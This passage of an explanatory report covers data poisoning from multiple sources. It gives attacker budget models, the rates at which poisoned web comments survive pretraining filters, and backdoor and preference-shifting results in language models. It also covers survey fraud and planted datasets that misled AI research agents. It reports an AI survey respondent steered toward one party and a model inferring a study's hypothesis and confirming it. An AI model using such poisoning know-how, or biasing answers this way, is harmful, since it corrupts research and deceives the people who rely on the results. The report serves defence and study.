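In the general case, let h be the probability of the bad outcome given the records sent so far. Rejection sampling multiplies the probability of each possible next record by the value of h after that record divided by the value of h before it. If the attacker controlled every record, the probability of a whole dataset would be multiplied by the product of these ratios, in which all the intermediate values of h cancel. For a dataset that leads to the bad outcome, h starts at μ and ends at 1, so the dataset would become 1/μ times as likely. The total probability of all such datasets would therefore rise from μ to 1.

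An attacker who controls only some of the records applies only some of the ratios. Suppose the corrupted sources are chosen at random, so that each record is open to tampering with probability q = pk/N. The multiplier for a given bad dataset then depends on which records are open. The geometric mean of the possible multipliers is (1/μ)^q, because each ratio appears in it raised to the power q. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric mean, so the average multiplier is at least (1/μ)^q. The probability of the bad outcome is therefore at least μ × (1/μ)^q = μ^(1 − q).

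This argument also solves a problem with earlier proofs. Those proofs showed that an attacker can raise the probability of a bad outcome under p-tampering, which assumes the attacker can change each record independently with probability p. Corrupting one of ten sources, chosen at random, also gives the attacker a 10% chance of being able to change any given record, but that chance isn't independent for records in the same source. With ten sources of 1,000 records each, independent tampering at 10% lets the attacker change about 100 records in every source, while corrupting one source lets the attacker change all 1,000 of its records and none in the others.

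The earlier proofs relied on independence, so Mahloujifar and colleagues could not reuse them. They instead adapted ideas from cryptographic research on coin tossing, where parties who distrust one another try to produce a shared random bit. The geometric mean depends only on each record's own chance of being open to the attacker, however the records are grouped.

The proof averages over random choices of sources, so it shows that some set of k sources achieves the increase, but not that every set does. For example, an attacker gains nothing by controlling a clinic whose records the analyst ignores.

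The attacker also needs a way to generate realistic records from every source. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem like too much power, but defend it by noting that cryptographers routinely give the attacker anything that might leak. In federated learning, the attacker doesn't need to see the honest parties' data, only their effect on the shared model. Computation is a more practical obstacle, because every simulated continuation ends with a complete run of the learning procedure. This is trivial when the procedure computes an average but impractical when it trains a large neural network, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle rather than how someone would attack a language model.

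### Records or whole sources

Much of the work on training-time poisoning does not model sources. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), for example, the attacker corrupts about a fraction η of a single sample. To compare this attacker with one who controls sources, suppose each of the N sources sends r records and set η = α. The record-level attacker may then alter any αNr records.

This attacker can do everything a flexible-set attacker can, by altering all the records in k chosen sources, since kr = αNr. A flexible-set attacker can do everything a fixed-set attacker can, by choosing the same sources. A fixed-set attacker can do everything a (k, p)-attacker can with those sources, because it may replace all their records and has already seen the rest of the data. This last comparison relies on honest sources not reacting to the attacker. In federated learning they do react, because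 each honest party trains a shared model that earlier poisoned updates may have changed.

The converse does not hold. With ten clinics of 1,000 records and α = 0.1, both a record-level attacker and an attacker confined to one clinic may alter 1,000 records. In the blood-pressure example, suppose the true average is 8 mmHg at every clinic. The confined attacker sets all the records in one clinic to the maximum of 40, while the record-level attacker does the same to 100 typical records in each clinic. Either attack raises the pooled average by 3.2, to 11.2. The median of the clinic averages stays at 8 under the confined attack but rises to 11.2 under the record-level attack, because every clinic's average rises to 11.2.

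An analyst who pools the records and ignores where they came from loses this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues show that, for any learner that merges the data first, there is a vulnerable learning problem that has a perfect answer. On that problem, a fixed-set attacker who corrupts a fraction α of the sources can cause an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. If one source in ten is corrupt, that threshold is about 1.4%.

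### One owner behind several vendors

The formal models already allow corrupted sources to work together, so they still apply when one owner secretly controls several supposedly independent vendors. But an analyst who counts company names may set k too low, planning for one corrupt vendor in ten when a single dishonest owner controls four or five.

Controlling one more source can change the result suddenly. If an owner controls four of the ten clinics and reports a fall of 40 from each, the median of the clinic averages stays at 8, because the two middle values still come from clinics the owner doesn't control. If the owner also controls a fifth clinic, one of the middle values becomes 40 and the median jumps to 24.

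Hidden ownership also lets an attacker spread poisoned records across several sources. In the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, fully controlling one of ten sources gives the same guaranteed increase as tampering with a fifth of the records in five of them. Each of those five would look mostly normal, so a reviewer looking for a single suspicious vendor might not find one.

Some defences depend on counting vendors. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) considers a developer who fine-tunes a model on datasets from several sources, some of which may be poisoned. It assumes that the developer knows which source sent each example and that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. If four vendors' data teach the wanted behaviour, someone who owns four other vendors can break the second assumption by putting the same product promotion in all four of their datasets.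 The paper gives contracted vendors as a case where the developer knows the sources, but a contract that names the vendor may not reveal who owns that vendor.

If the analyst discovers that several vendors share an owner, the models need little change. The analyst can treat the owner as one source, or keep the vendors separate and add a limit on the whole group, as Kim does with nested capacities that run from patient profiles up to networks.

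### A vendor that resells another's data

Resale is harder to fit into these models. Suppose ten vendors each send 1,000 records, and vendor B bought 300 of its records from vendor A. If A is corrupt, 1,300 of the 10,000 pooled records are bad, although only one vendor is dishonest. In the blood-pressure example, the pooled average would rise by 4.2 instead of 3.2.

B is honest, but its dataset is no longer intact, so it counts as corrupted under the fixed-set definition. That makes k = 2 and α = 0.2, which overstates the attacker's power because 700 of B's records are still uncorrupted. The (k, p) model can describe a partly corrupted source, but it uses the same p for every corrupted source, and here A would need p = 1 and B about 0.3.

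Resale between vendors causes problems even when every vendor is honest. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that the honest datasets are independent draws. If vendors A and B share records, their results will tend to agree, and an analyst may mistake that agreement for two separate confirmations. Resale also weakens a limit on each vendor, since A's records can enter once under A's limit and again under B's.

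The analyst could instead limit records by where they originated, if B discloses that. The records that originated with A and the records that B delivered share the 300 resold records, but neither group contains the other. Limits on these two groups would therefore not be nested, unlike limits on a common owner and its vendors, because the owner's group contains the vendors' groups.

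## How is an attacker's budget measured, and what reduces it on the way to the dataset?

The formal models of multi-source attacks measure an attacker's budget in corrupted sources or in records the attacker may alter. Other work measures it in tokens, money or time, and an attack can look negligible in one unit and serious in another. These figures usually refer to records already in the dataset, but an outsider has to send more records than end up there, because crawlers miss some and filters remove others.

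### One attack in six units

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a gibberish backdoor. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens.

| Unit | Size of the attack | Defender who can use the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.00016% of tokens | An analyst who reports an average |
| Tokens | 420,000 | A developer whose records vary widely in length |
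| Records | 250 | A developer worried about backdoors |
| Sources | 1 to 250, depending on how many websites carry the documents | A hospital group or a buyer with named vendors |
| Money | Depends on the route | A platform that can make accounts or posts more expensive |
| Time | Depends on how fast the attacker publishes | A developer who retrains as new data arrive |

How much poisoned records shift an average depends on their share of the dataset. In the clinic example, 250 invented patients raise the average fall in blood pressure by 6.4 mmHg when added to 1,000 real patients, but by only 0.008 mmHg when added to a million. For a simple backdoor, the number of poisoned examples is more informative than their share, since extra clean text does little to dilute their effect.

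For other attacks on trained models, neither the poisoned share nor the number of poisoned examples is enough by itself. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) kept the poisoned share at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 photographs to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned photographs from 5 to 500. With each attack in the set-up of its original paper, the success rate of one fell from 100% to 26%, while that of another, a backdoor with correct-looking labels, rose from 6% to 92%. In a common set-up, success rates were mostly much lower and again followed no consistent trend. A claim that an attacker controls 1% of the data therefore means little without the size of the dataset and the type of attack.

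Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest a test for engineers who don't know which attack to expect. The engineer plants an artificially easy backdoor, with a trigger that covers 5% of each input, and retrains the model with different shares of poison to find where the backdoor's success rate climbs steeply. For one model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, this happened at 0.006%, or three of the 50,000 photographs. They argue that realistic backdoors use smaller triggers and need more poison, so the figure serves as a lower bound on what an attacker needs. The engineer can then compare it with the number of photographs one contributor may upload.

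Researchers also count edits differently. A common definition measures the budget as the number of insertions and removals that separate the clean dataset from the poisoned one. Adding an invented patient therefore counts as one edit, and changing a label counts as two, because the attacker removes the old record and inserts a new one. Wang and Feizi restate this definition in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* before proposing an alternative.

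Counting sources is a good way to measure an attacker's budget when ten hospitals supply the data, but it works less well for the web. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten ordinary words, such as "airplane" and "dog", and checked which websites supplied the first 100 results. The largest source for each word supplied between 5 and 14 of those results. An attacker who poisons even 10% of one category would control only 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 equal categories.

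That 0.01% can still be cheap to obtain. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60 by buying expired web domains. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned images, so $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 of them. Almost anyone could have afforded this attack, even though the percentage makes it look harmless.

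### Records sent and records that arrive

If an attacker sends s records and each reaches the dataset with probability p, the expected number added is q = ps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, propose a method called HALFLIFE for estimating p for text that an outsider places on other people's web pages. It multiplies three probabilities:

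p = P(the page can carry the text) × P(the text survives extraction) × P(the page survives filtering)

The second and third are conditional on the text reaching that stage. Extraction here means turning a web page into plain text, which discards menus and other surrounding material.

The researchers applied HALFLIFE to public comments. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training datasets. The researchers scanned 181,857 of its pages and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of these pages with short questions and answers. They then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The table shows what happened to 190,000 pages at these stages.

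| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | | 190,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes general rules, such as length and repetition | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

The three filters together let through about 5.5% of the pages that reach them. About 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries therefore end up in the dataset (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013). The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. At 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the dataset has to try roughly 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for someone who automates the posting.

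The true number of attempts may be higher. The 3.4% covers pages on which the researchers detected comments, whether or not a stranger could post a new one. An appendix classes only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, as open to posting without an account, although its page counts don't match those in the main text. If the attacker could use only such pages, p would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise above 800,000. It's also impossible to tell from the stored copies how many comments a moderator or spam filter would have removed.

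The 250-document target may be wrong for comments too. It comes from an attack that used long documents to teach a model to produce gibberish. The test comments averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original attack. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which would take more than six million attempts.

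The researchers had a language model improve the writing of the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase the comments' odds of survival. This may be because the filters are applied to whole pages, of which a comment is only a small part.

An advertiser had almost no chance of getting text into the training data, whatever the budget, even though advertisements also let outsiders put content on other people's pages. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. Of those slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three-quarters of the slots held an advertisement in a separate frame, which the crawler's text extraction does not read. Another 5.6% contained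 readable text, but it consisted of automatic topic links and stray code, none of it from an advertiser.

Survival also depends on whose pipeline the records enter. Zhang and colleagues collected output from Poison Fountain, a service that generates deliberately faulty text and code for websites to serve to AI crawlers, and ran it through copies of four published filtering pipelines. Three of them kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the text, so between one and about 500 of every thousand captured documents could reach the dataset. The fourth pipeline, which handles code, kept 93.6% of the faulty programs, compared with 95.0% of ordinary programs from GitHub. Human reviewers had found errors in two-thirds of a sample of the faulty programs. The filters check whether a record looks like normal text or code, so faulty programs that look normal can pass.

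The same team traced such output into a released dataset in one case. Nepenthes is a program that traps crawlers in an endless series of nonsense pages, mainly to waste their time. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 archives held 36 pages from a Nepenthes site, and one of these appeared in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from the archives. The researchers' copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3% of such pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to pass. The result matches that estimate, though a single page is weak evidence.

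### What surviving comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues used such comments as poison to shift models' preference between two named companies, and they also tested shares below 0.1%. The table shows the increase in preference relative to an unpoisoned model of the same size, before and after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Increase before tuning (percentage points) | Increase after tuning (percentage points) | Share remaining |
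|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 | 18% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

In the larger model, a hundredth of the poison produced more than half of the effect before tuning. After tuning, little of the effect remained at any share of poison, and with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a difference of two or three points may be noise. When the researchers made the comments look more natural by removing their question and answer labels, the largest model showed no measurable effect after tuning.

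Even the smallest share of poison in this experiment would require a large campaign. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to get that many comments into the dataset. The survival study and the training experiment each support part of the attack, but 190,000 attempts would insert far less poison than was used in any of the runs with the largest model.

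### What enlarges a budget after entry

Once records are in the dataset, the pipeline can increase their influence. An analyst may give extra weight to a source that seems reliable. If a source supplies a share β of the records and each of its records counts w times, its share of the result becomes

wβ / (1 − β + wβ)

In the clinic example, a trusted clinic with a tenth of the patients and a weight of 5 has 36% of the influence on the average. If that clinic falsifies all its records to show a fall of 40 mmHg, the average moves by 11.4 mmHg, compared with 3.2 mmHg with equal weights. A small source with a good reputation can therefore be a better target than a large one with a poor reputation.

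Training a language model on the same source several times has a similar effect. With four passes over an encyclopaedia and one over the rest of the web, 63 poisoned encyclopaedia articles account for 252 training examples. These may not have the same effect as 252 different articles, and Souly and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question because its 250 poisoned documents all had different text. If they are right that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, repeated passes should help the attacker by providing more steps.

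The comment experiment shows at least that repetition can work. Each poisoned dataset drew on only 40 distinct examples, so at the lowest share the largest model must have seen each one roughly 260 times, and its preference still shifted. The study did not include a comparison run with 10,000 different comments. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that backdoors are easier to learn with longer training and importance sampling, which shows the model some records more often than others, because both help it memorise unusual records.

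Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose and train on the result. This can multiply some kinds of poison and remove others. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds into pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the pages paragraph by paragraph. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages. Random characters meant to teach gibberish survived in 1.2%, and instructions repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. The fourth kind paired harmful answers with a trigger meant to release them. The answers survived in 70.0% of the pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

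If a developer made five such rewrites of every page and kept the original, a false claim would appear about 4.3 times on average, while random characters would appear only about 1.06 times. Rewriting could therefore make propaganda more effective while protecting against most backdoors that rely on an odd string of characters. Training only on the rewrites would remove nearly all of the random characters.

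### What each additional source costs

Because false accounts take work to create and maintain, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that an attacker's costs grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data compromised, but they don't measure any prices.

A simple cost model shows why limits on each source matter. Write F for the cost of one more source, v for the cost of one more record and c for the source capacity. Sending s records then costs about

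F × s/c + v × s

Caps on records per account and identity checks work much better together than separately. Suppose an account costs $2 and a record costs 1 cent. Without a cap, an attacker can send 10,000 records through one account for $102. If the platform accepts only ten records per account, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts and pays $2,100, which raises the price of a record from about 1 cent to 21 cents. If an identity check also raises the price of an account to $20, the total becomes $20,100. Without the cap, the same check would add only $18.

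Platforms can apply such measures to many websites at once. In the appendix to the comment study, 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a program for running websites. A change to its default settings, such as requiring an account before posting, could affect most of the pages this attack relies on.

Some routes cost less per source. An attacker who buys an expired domain gets a source with many records already attached and has no account check to pass. Volunteers can also reduce the cost. The developer of Poison Fountain asks website owners to forward crawlers' requests to the service, so their sites serve its output at no cost per site to the developer. This appears to have had little reach so far. All the output that Zhang and colleagues verified in Common Crawl at addresses disclosed on Reddit came from sites run by the tools' own developers. They also checked one independent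 site that used Poison Fountain and found no record of it in Common Crawl.

### Counting time instead of records

Wang and Feizi start from the problem that an open channel may have no upper limit on records. An attacker can always post more, or pose as more users. But the attacker cannot post last year. They therefore measure an attack by the dates on which its records became available for collection:

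- **Earliness** is the time from the first poisoned record to the end of data collection.
- **Duration** is the time from the first poisoned record to the last.

Earliness and duration both include the first and last periods, and both apply to records the attacker removes as well as those inserted. If collection ends in December and the attacker posts from March to May, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three months, regardless of how many records the attacker posts.

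A defender can use these limits by training a separate classifier on each month's data and letting the latest 24 classifiers vote. Suppose 16 of them label a headline "politics" and 8 label it "travel". An attack that began three months before the end of collection can affect only three classifiers, so "politics" still wins by at least 13 to 11. An attack that began four months before the end could force a tie. If each classifier instead trains on n months of data, one poisoned month can change up to n votes, and an attack lasting τ months can change up to τ + n − 1.

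Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines published by HuffPost, a news site, between 2012 and 2017. With one month of data per classifier and 24 votes, the method provably protected a sizeable share of predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of collection, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The limit on duration is tighter because the attacker can choose which months to poison, while an attack limited by how early it starts has to fall in the most recent months. The method reduced accuracy only slightly, but the task was hard, and an undefended classifier put only 54% of headlines in the right one of 41 categories.

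An attacker who has been posting for years can exceed any such limit. The method also depends on dates that the attacker cannot set directly. A company can usually trust its own log of when users submitted data, but a web page's date is less reliable. If a developer dates a page by when its address first appeared in a list, an attacker can buy the domain after it expires and post new content that gets the old date. The developer can avoid this by recording when the pipeline first collected that exact content.

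Time limits can be combined with limits on the number of records. In the headline classifier, each record enters the training data of only n classifiers, so a few poisoned records can change only a few votes, however long the attack lasts. The method therefore covers an attacker who sends unlimited records in a short time or a few records over many years, but not one who sends many records over many years.

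## Have bad records from one source changed real results?

In the best-documented case, a survey business sold fabricated answers for about ten years to clients including hospitals and universities. Much of the other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers made the bad records themselves, or from calculations of what an attacker could do. There are also suspected campaigns to publish misleading material, which may end up in training data.

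| Case | Who supplied the records | How they entered | Effect on a result | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op4G and Slice | Staff and paid recruits | Mixed with genuine answers and sold | One study retracted, another repeated with the same main findings | Money |
| AI agents in online surveys | Probably people paid per survey | Accounts on survey platforms | Raised an average on one platform | Probably money |
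| AI respondents in election polls | A researcher | Never entered a real poll | Could reverse the leader in close polls, by calculation | To show that steering is possible |
| Planted research datasets | Researchers | Data repositories | False conclusions in about half of test runs | To show that steering is possible |
| Pravda network | A Russian-linked influence network | Open websites, including Wikipedia | None demonstrated | Influence |

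### A decade of invented survey answers

Op4G, short for "Opinions for Good", started in 2010. It paid people to take surveys and split the money between them and a charity of their choice, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026). Some clients wanted hard-to-find respondents, and prosecutors say the company's founders began to invent them.

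The fraud later spread to a second company, Slice. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire announced charges against eight people (*Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*). Three had pleaded guilty by March 2026, according to the office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, and the charges against the others were still allegations.

The companies paid recruits, whom they called "ants", a small fee to pose as genuine respondents. The organisers told the ants how to answer screening questions and how long to spend on each survey, and encouraged them to hide their locations with VPNs. These instructions covered what a client is most likely to check, such as whether respondents qualify, whether they rushed, and whether many answers came from the same place. Some organisers also filled in large numbers of surveys themselves.

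Staff often mixed the invented answers with real ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs". A client therefore received one dataset from one vendor, with no column showing which respondents were genuine and no separate sources to compare.

Between 2014 and early 2025, the two companies billed clients more than $10 million for work that contained false data. In the later years, such work brought in about 90% of their revenue. A single survey could contain both real and false answers, so the 90% figure is not the share of answers that were false.

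An insider exposed the scheme. A new chief operating officer, hired by Op4G in February 2022, discovered it about six months later and became a whistleblower. By then the fraud had been running for roughly eight years.

Its effect on research is harder to establish. In June 2026, a cancer journal retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. The researchers could not tell whether they had received false data, but they had lost confidence in their conclusions and asked for the retraction. A University of Chicago team had used Op4G to survey 3,200 people for two studies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The university told Retraction Watch that it would make any appropriate corrections.

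Only one of the reported cases allows a before-and-after comparison. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, bought survey data from Op4G in 2013, before the fraud, and was pleased with its quality. He hired the company again in 2020 for a project on measuring mindfulness. An FBI agent later told him that not all the data were fake, but nobody could say how badly his own were affected. He discarded the whole dataset and collected a new one. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings stayed the same.

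Researchers lost years of work and one published paper to the fraud, but there is no clear evidence that it reversed a finding. Victorson doesn't know how many invented answers were in his own data, so we can't tell from his result how much damage they did in other studies.

### From paid recruits to AI agents

Other people fake survey responses without a dishonest company organising them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found social networks where people swap advice on getting into paid surveys. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the fee. Litman also found people buying and selling worker identification numbers for MTurk, a platform for paid online tasks, which makes a cap on records per account less effective.

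AI agents can now do this work too. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the seven-platform survey by Zhang and colleagues, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) say the agents come from participants who want to earn a few dollars.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* concluded that they had not yet done so to online surveys, though two of the researchers worked for Prolific, a survey platform. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that recent warnings overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Differences between platforms may explain part of the disagreement. In the seven-platform survey, the flagged share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Prolific's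 share was not significantly higher than the share among people who took the survey in person.

An agent that evades detection may not be worth running for someone who only wants the survey fee. Zhang and colleagues asked an independent expert with full knowledge of their detection tests to build one. After repeated trials against the survey, the agent passed every test the expert had tried to beat. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run when participants earned $1. Six other agents, built by experts who hadn't seen the survey, each failed at least one test.

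Those costs would matter much less to someone trying to change an election poll. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, calculated that changing the leader in polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign would have taken at most 52 responses. At $6.23 each, 52 responses cost about $324.

Westwood used seven national polls with an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding q artificial respondents who all favour the trailing candidate to a poll of n people cancels a lead of q/n. In a poll of average size, 10 artificial respondents cancel a lead of 0.6 percentage points, and 52 cancel one of 3.3 points. Moving the new result outside the poll's margin of error would take 55 to 97 artificial respondents.

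Westwood calculated the attack's effect on real polls but did not carry it out, so no published result changed. Westwood did build the simulated respondent, which used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and gave each simulated person an age, income, education and other characteristics. It kept a record of its earlier answers, typed at a human pace and made occasional spelling mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which test whether respondents follow an instruction or have read a passage.

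With no political instruction, the simulated people chose the Republican 38.3% of the time in a question about the 2028 election. When Westwood told the model to give answers favourable to the Republicans, this rose to 97.3%. The model also had instructions to report each person's party truthfully, and the mix of parties hardly changed. A pollster who checked only for too many Republicans in the sample would therefore have missed the manipulation.

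An attacker would still need accounts on the panel, and the pollster would have to select those accounts. Westwood thinks that panels anyone can join are the most exposed, and that polls using random telephone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

### False datasets for AI researchers

An attacker can also put bad records where analysts look for data. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested this on AI agents that search for data, analyse it and write up the findings. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

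For each of five social questions, the researchers made two false versions of a genuine dataset to support opposite conclusions. They placed one version at a time on a data-sharing platform such as GitHub or Kaggle. One researcher made the false data, and another wrote the agents' instructions without mentioning any dataset. Three agents each ran three instructions per topic, five times with each false version, for a total of 450 runs.

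The genuine dataset on discrimination in hiring ended in 2021, so the researchers dated some of their invented studies later and had them show discrimination growing or shrinking. The dataset had no genuine records from those years to contradict them. Similarly, when a backdoor trigger never appears in clean text, no clean examples counteract it.

Every false dataset also came with misleading documentation, which sometimes criticised the genuine data. The models were untouched and only the data they analysed were false, so this was not training-time poisoning. It was also not prompt injection, because the attack did not use hidden instructions to the agent.

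The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.2% of runs. In 49.6%, the final write-up adopted its findings without a caveat, and in another 9.8% it included false results with a caveat or some doubt about the data. The attack worked about equally often for each of the two opposite conclusions, so it didn't depend on matching the agents' existing bias.

The attack failed in the remaining 183 runs, but seldom because the agents detected it. In 71 of the 183 (39%), they never downloaded the false dataset. Some had searched for a word as broad as "fertility", which returned so many datasets that they missed the false one. Others had used so many search terms that it didn't appear. Agents identified deliberate manipulation in only four of the 450 runs, and in another 23 they noticed something wrong but attributed it to an error.

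A more critical instruction appeared to make agents less likely to reach a poisoned conclusion. They did so in 61.3% of runs when the instruction was a single neutral sentence, and in 26.7% when it asked for a critical analysis and warned of methodological problems. However, the download rate also fell, from 90.7% to 76.7%, and Gyevnár and colleagues attribute a large part of the apparent resistance to agents that never retrieved the data.

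The lower download rate explains only part of the difference. If agents had been equally likely to adopt the false findings after downloading them, it would have reduced poisoned conclusions to about 52%. The rest of the drop came from agents that downloaded the false data but didn't use it in their conclusions. They often judged it statistically too weak or unsuited to the method they had been asked to use, and sometimes rejected it because it hadn't been peer reviewed. These are reasonable grounds for leaving out a dataset, but they would also exclude many honest ones, and an attacker could avoid them with a larger or better-designed fake. The critical instruction did not significantly increase how often agents flagged the data as suspicious.

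The download rate might be different on the open internet. The researchers kept the datasets in private repositories to avoid spreading false data, and gave the agents a search tool that made the datasets look public. They told the agents to try this tool first. All five topics were also social questions on which the evidence is unsettled, and false data about a well-established result might be less convincing.

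In a second set of 450 runs, a third of the agents had to audit each dataset before using it. They looked for citations, signs of use by others, statistical oddities and conflicts with related datasets, and considered whether someone might have manipulated it. None of these 150 runs ended in a poisoned conclusion without a caveat, although 8.7% contained some false results. Agents flagged the false dataset in 77.3% of the audited runs, and in three cases they advised against using a genuine one.

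Conflict with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating. An agent can check for such conflicts only if it has more than one source, and the attacker here controlled just one. The agents assigned the ratings themselves, so the result shows which evidence influenced their ratings rather than which check is most accurate.

### Suspected campaigns

Attempts to poison language models through the open web are harder to confirm, because outsiders usually can't see what a developer trained on. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) says that the Russian-linked Pravda network places manipulated content on open sites, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz warns that developers may later scrape this content into training data, or that AI systems may find it when they search for an answer.

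This content is meant to influence people, which makes it closer to deliberate poisoning than the survey fraud was. But it may be aimed at human readers, with any effect on AI models a bonus. To confirm that it poisoned a model, someone would have to find it in the training data and show that it changed the model's behavior. The crawler-trap page found in FineWeb meets only the first condition.

Hershkovitz presents the network as one of four real-world cases, but none of the other three shows bad records from one trusted source changing real results. One is a 2018 research study in which small changes to medical data misled models that work with warfarin, a blood thinner. Another concerns Wikipedia and LAION, an image collection. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned part of LAION for $60. The third is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behavior changed quickly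 in 2016 through conversations with users. People did corrupt a real system through the data they supplied, but that data came openly from many users rather than from one trusted source.

### Why false records for money are different

The Op4G ants had to produce answers that a client would accept. They gained nothing from making the client's theory look right or wrong, which affects how much damage their answers were likely to do.

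Suppose a survey shows one message to half its respondents and a second message to the other half. Among genuine respondents, 60% agree with the first and 50% with the second, a difference of 10 percentage points. Now suppose 30% of the respondents in each half are fake and answer at random. Agreement falls to 57% for the first message and stays at 50% for the second. The difference shrinks to 7 points, but more respondents still agree with the first message.

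The same number of fake respondents could change the result far more if they wanted the second message to win. If they all rejected the first message and accepted the second, support for the first would fall to 42% and support for the second would rise to 65%, turning the first message's 10-point lead into a 23-point deficit. They would need to know what the analyst will compare and have a reason to care about the outcome, but they wouldn't need to be any harder to detect.

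Careless answers can create false relationships as well as weaken real differences. If fake respondents tick "agree" for everything, unrelated questions will appear to be related. But the person inventing the answers didn't choose this error, and it may push the result in either direction.

The Op4G case is therefore good evidence that false records from a supplier the client trusts can get past the client's checks for years. Kim's attack on treatment-effect estimates also relies on false records getting past checks, but Kim's attacker picks the records that move the estimate furthest. Nothing in the public account of Op4G suggests that anyone chose answers this way.

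AI respondents may make the line between the two less clear. When Westwood repeated an experiment on public support for attacking democracies and non-democracies, the model guessed the study's purpose in 84.7% of trials in one condition and 96.3% in the other. He warns that such a model can then produce answers that confirm the researcher's hypothesis, even without being told to. Someone who runs the model only for the fee could therefore bias a study in a consistent direction without knowing what it was about.

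The known cases are also a poor guide to how often people deliberately steer results. Op4G and Slice sold false data in bulk and involved people on several continents, yet exposing them still took years and depended on an insider. Someone who adds 52 responses to a single poll leaves far less evidence and may not need an accomplice.

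## How can a few added records move an estimate from pooled data?

Each of Westwood's 52 artificial respondents would have counted once in a poll of about 1,600 people. In a study of whether a treatment works, one record can have fifty times that weight, so a corrupt source may need far fewer records. In a July 2026 preprint, Kim calculates how many it would need for one well-known method.

### The estimator

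Suppose several hospitals pool their records to find out whether a drug improves a health score. They want the average treatment effect, which is the average score if every patient took the drug minus the average if none did. Nobody can observe both scores for the same patient, and simply comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't is misleading if, for example, doctors mostly give it to healthier patients, who would have scored higher anyway.

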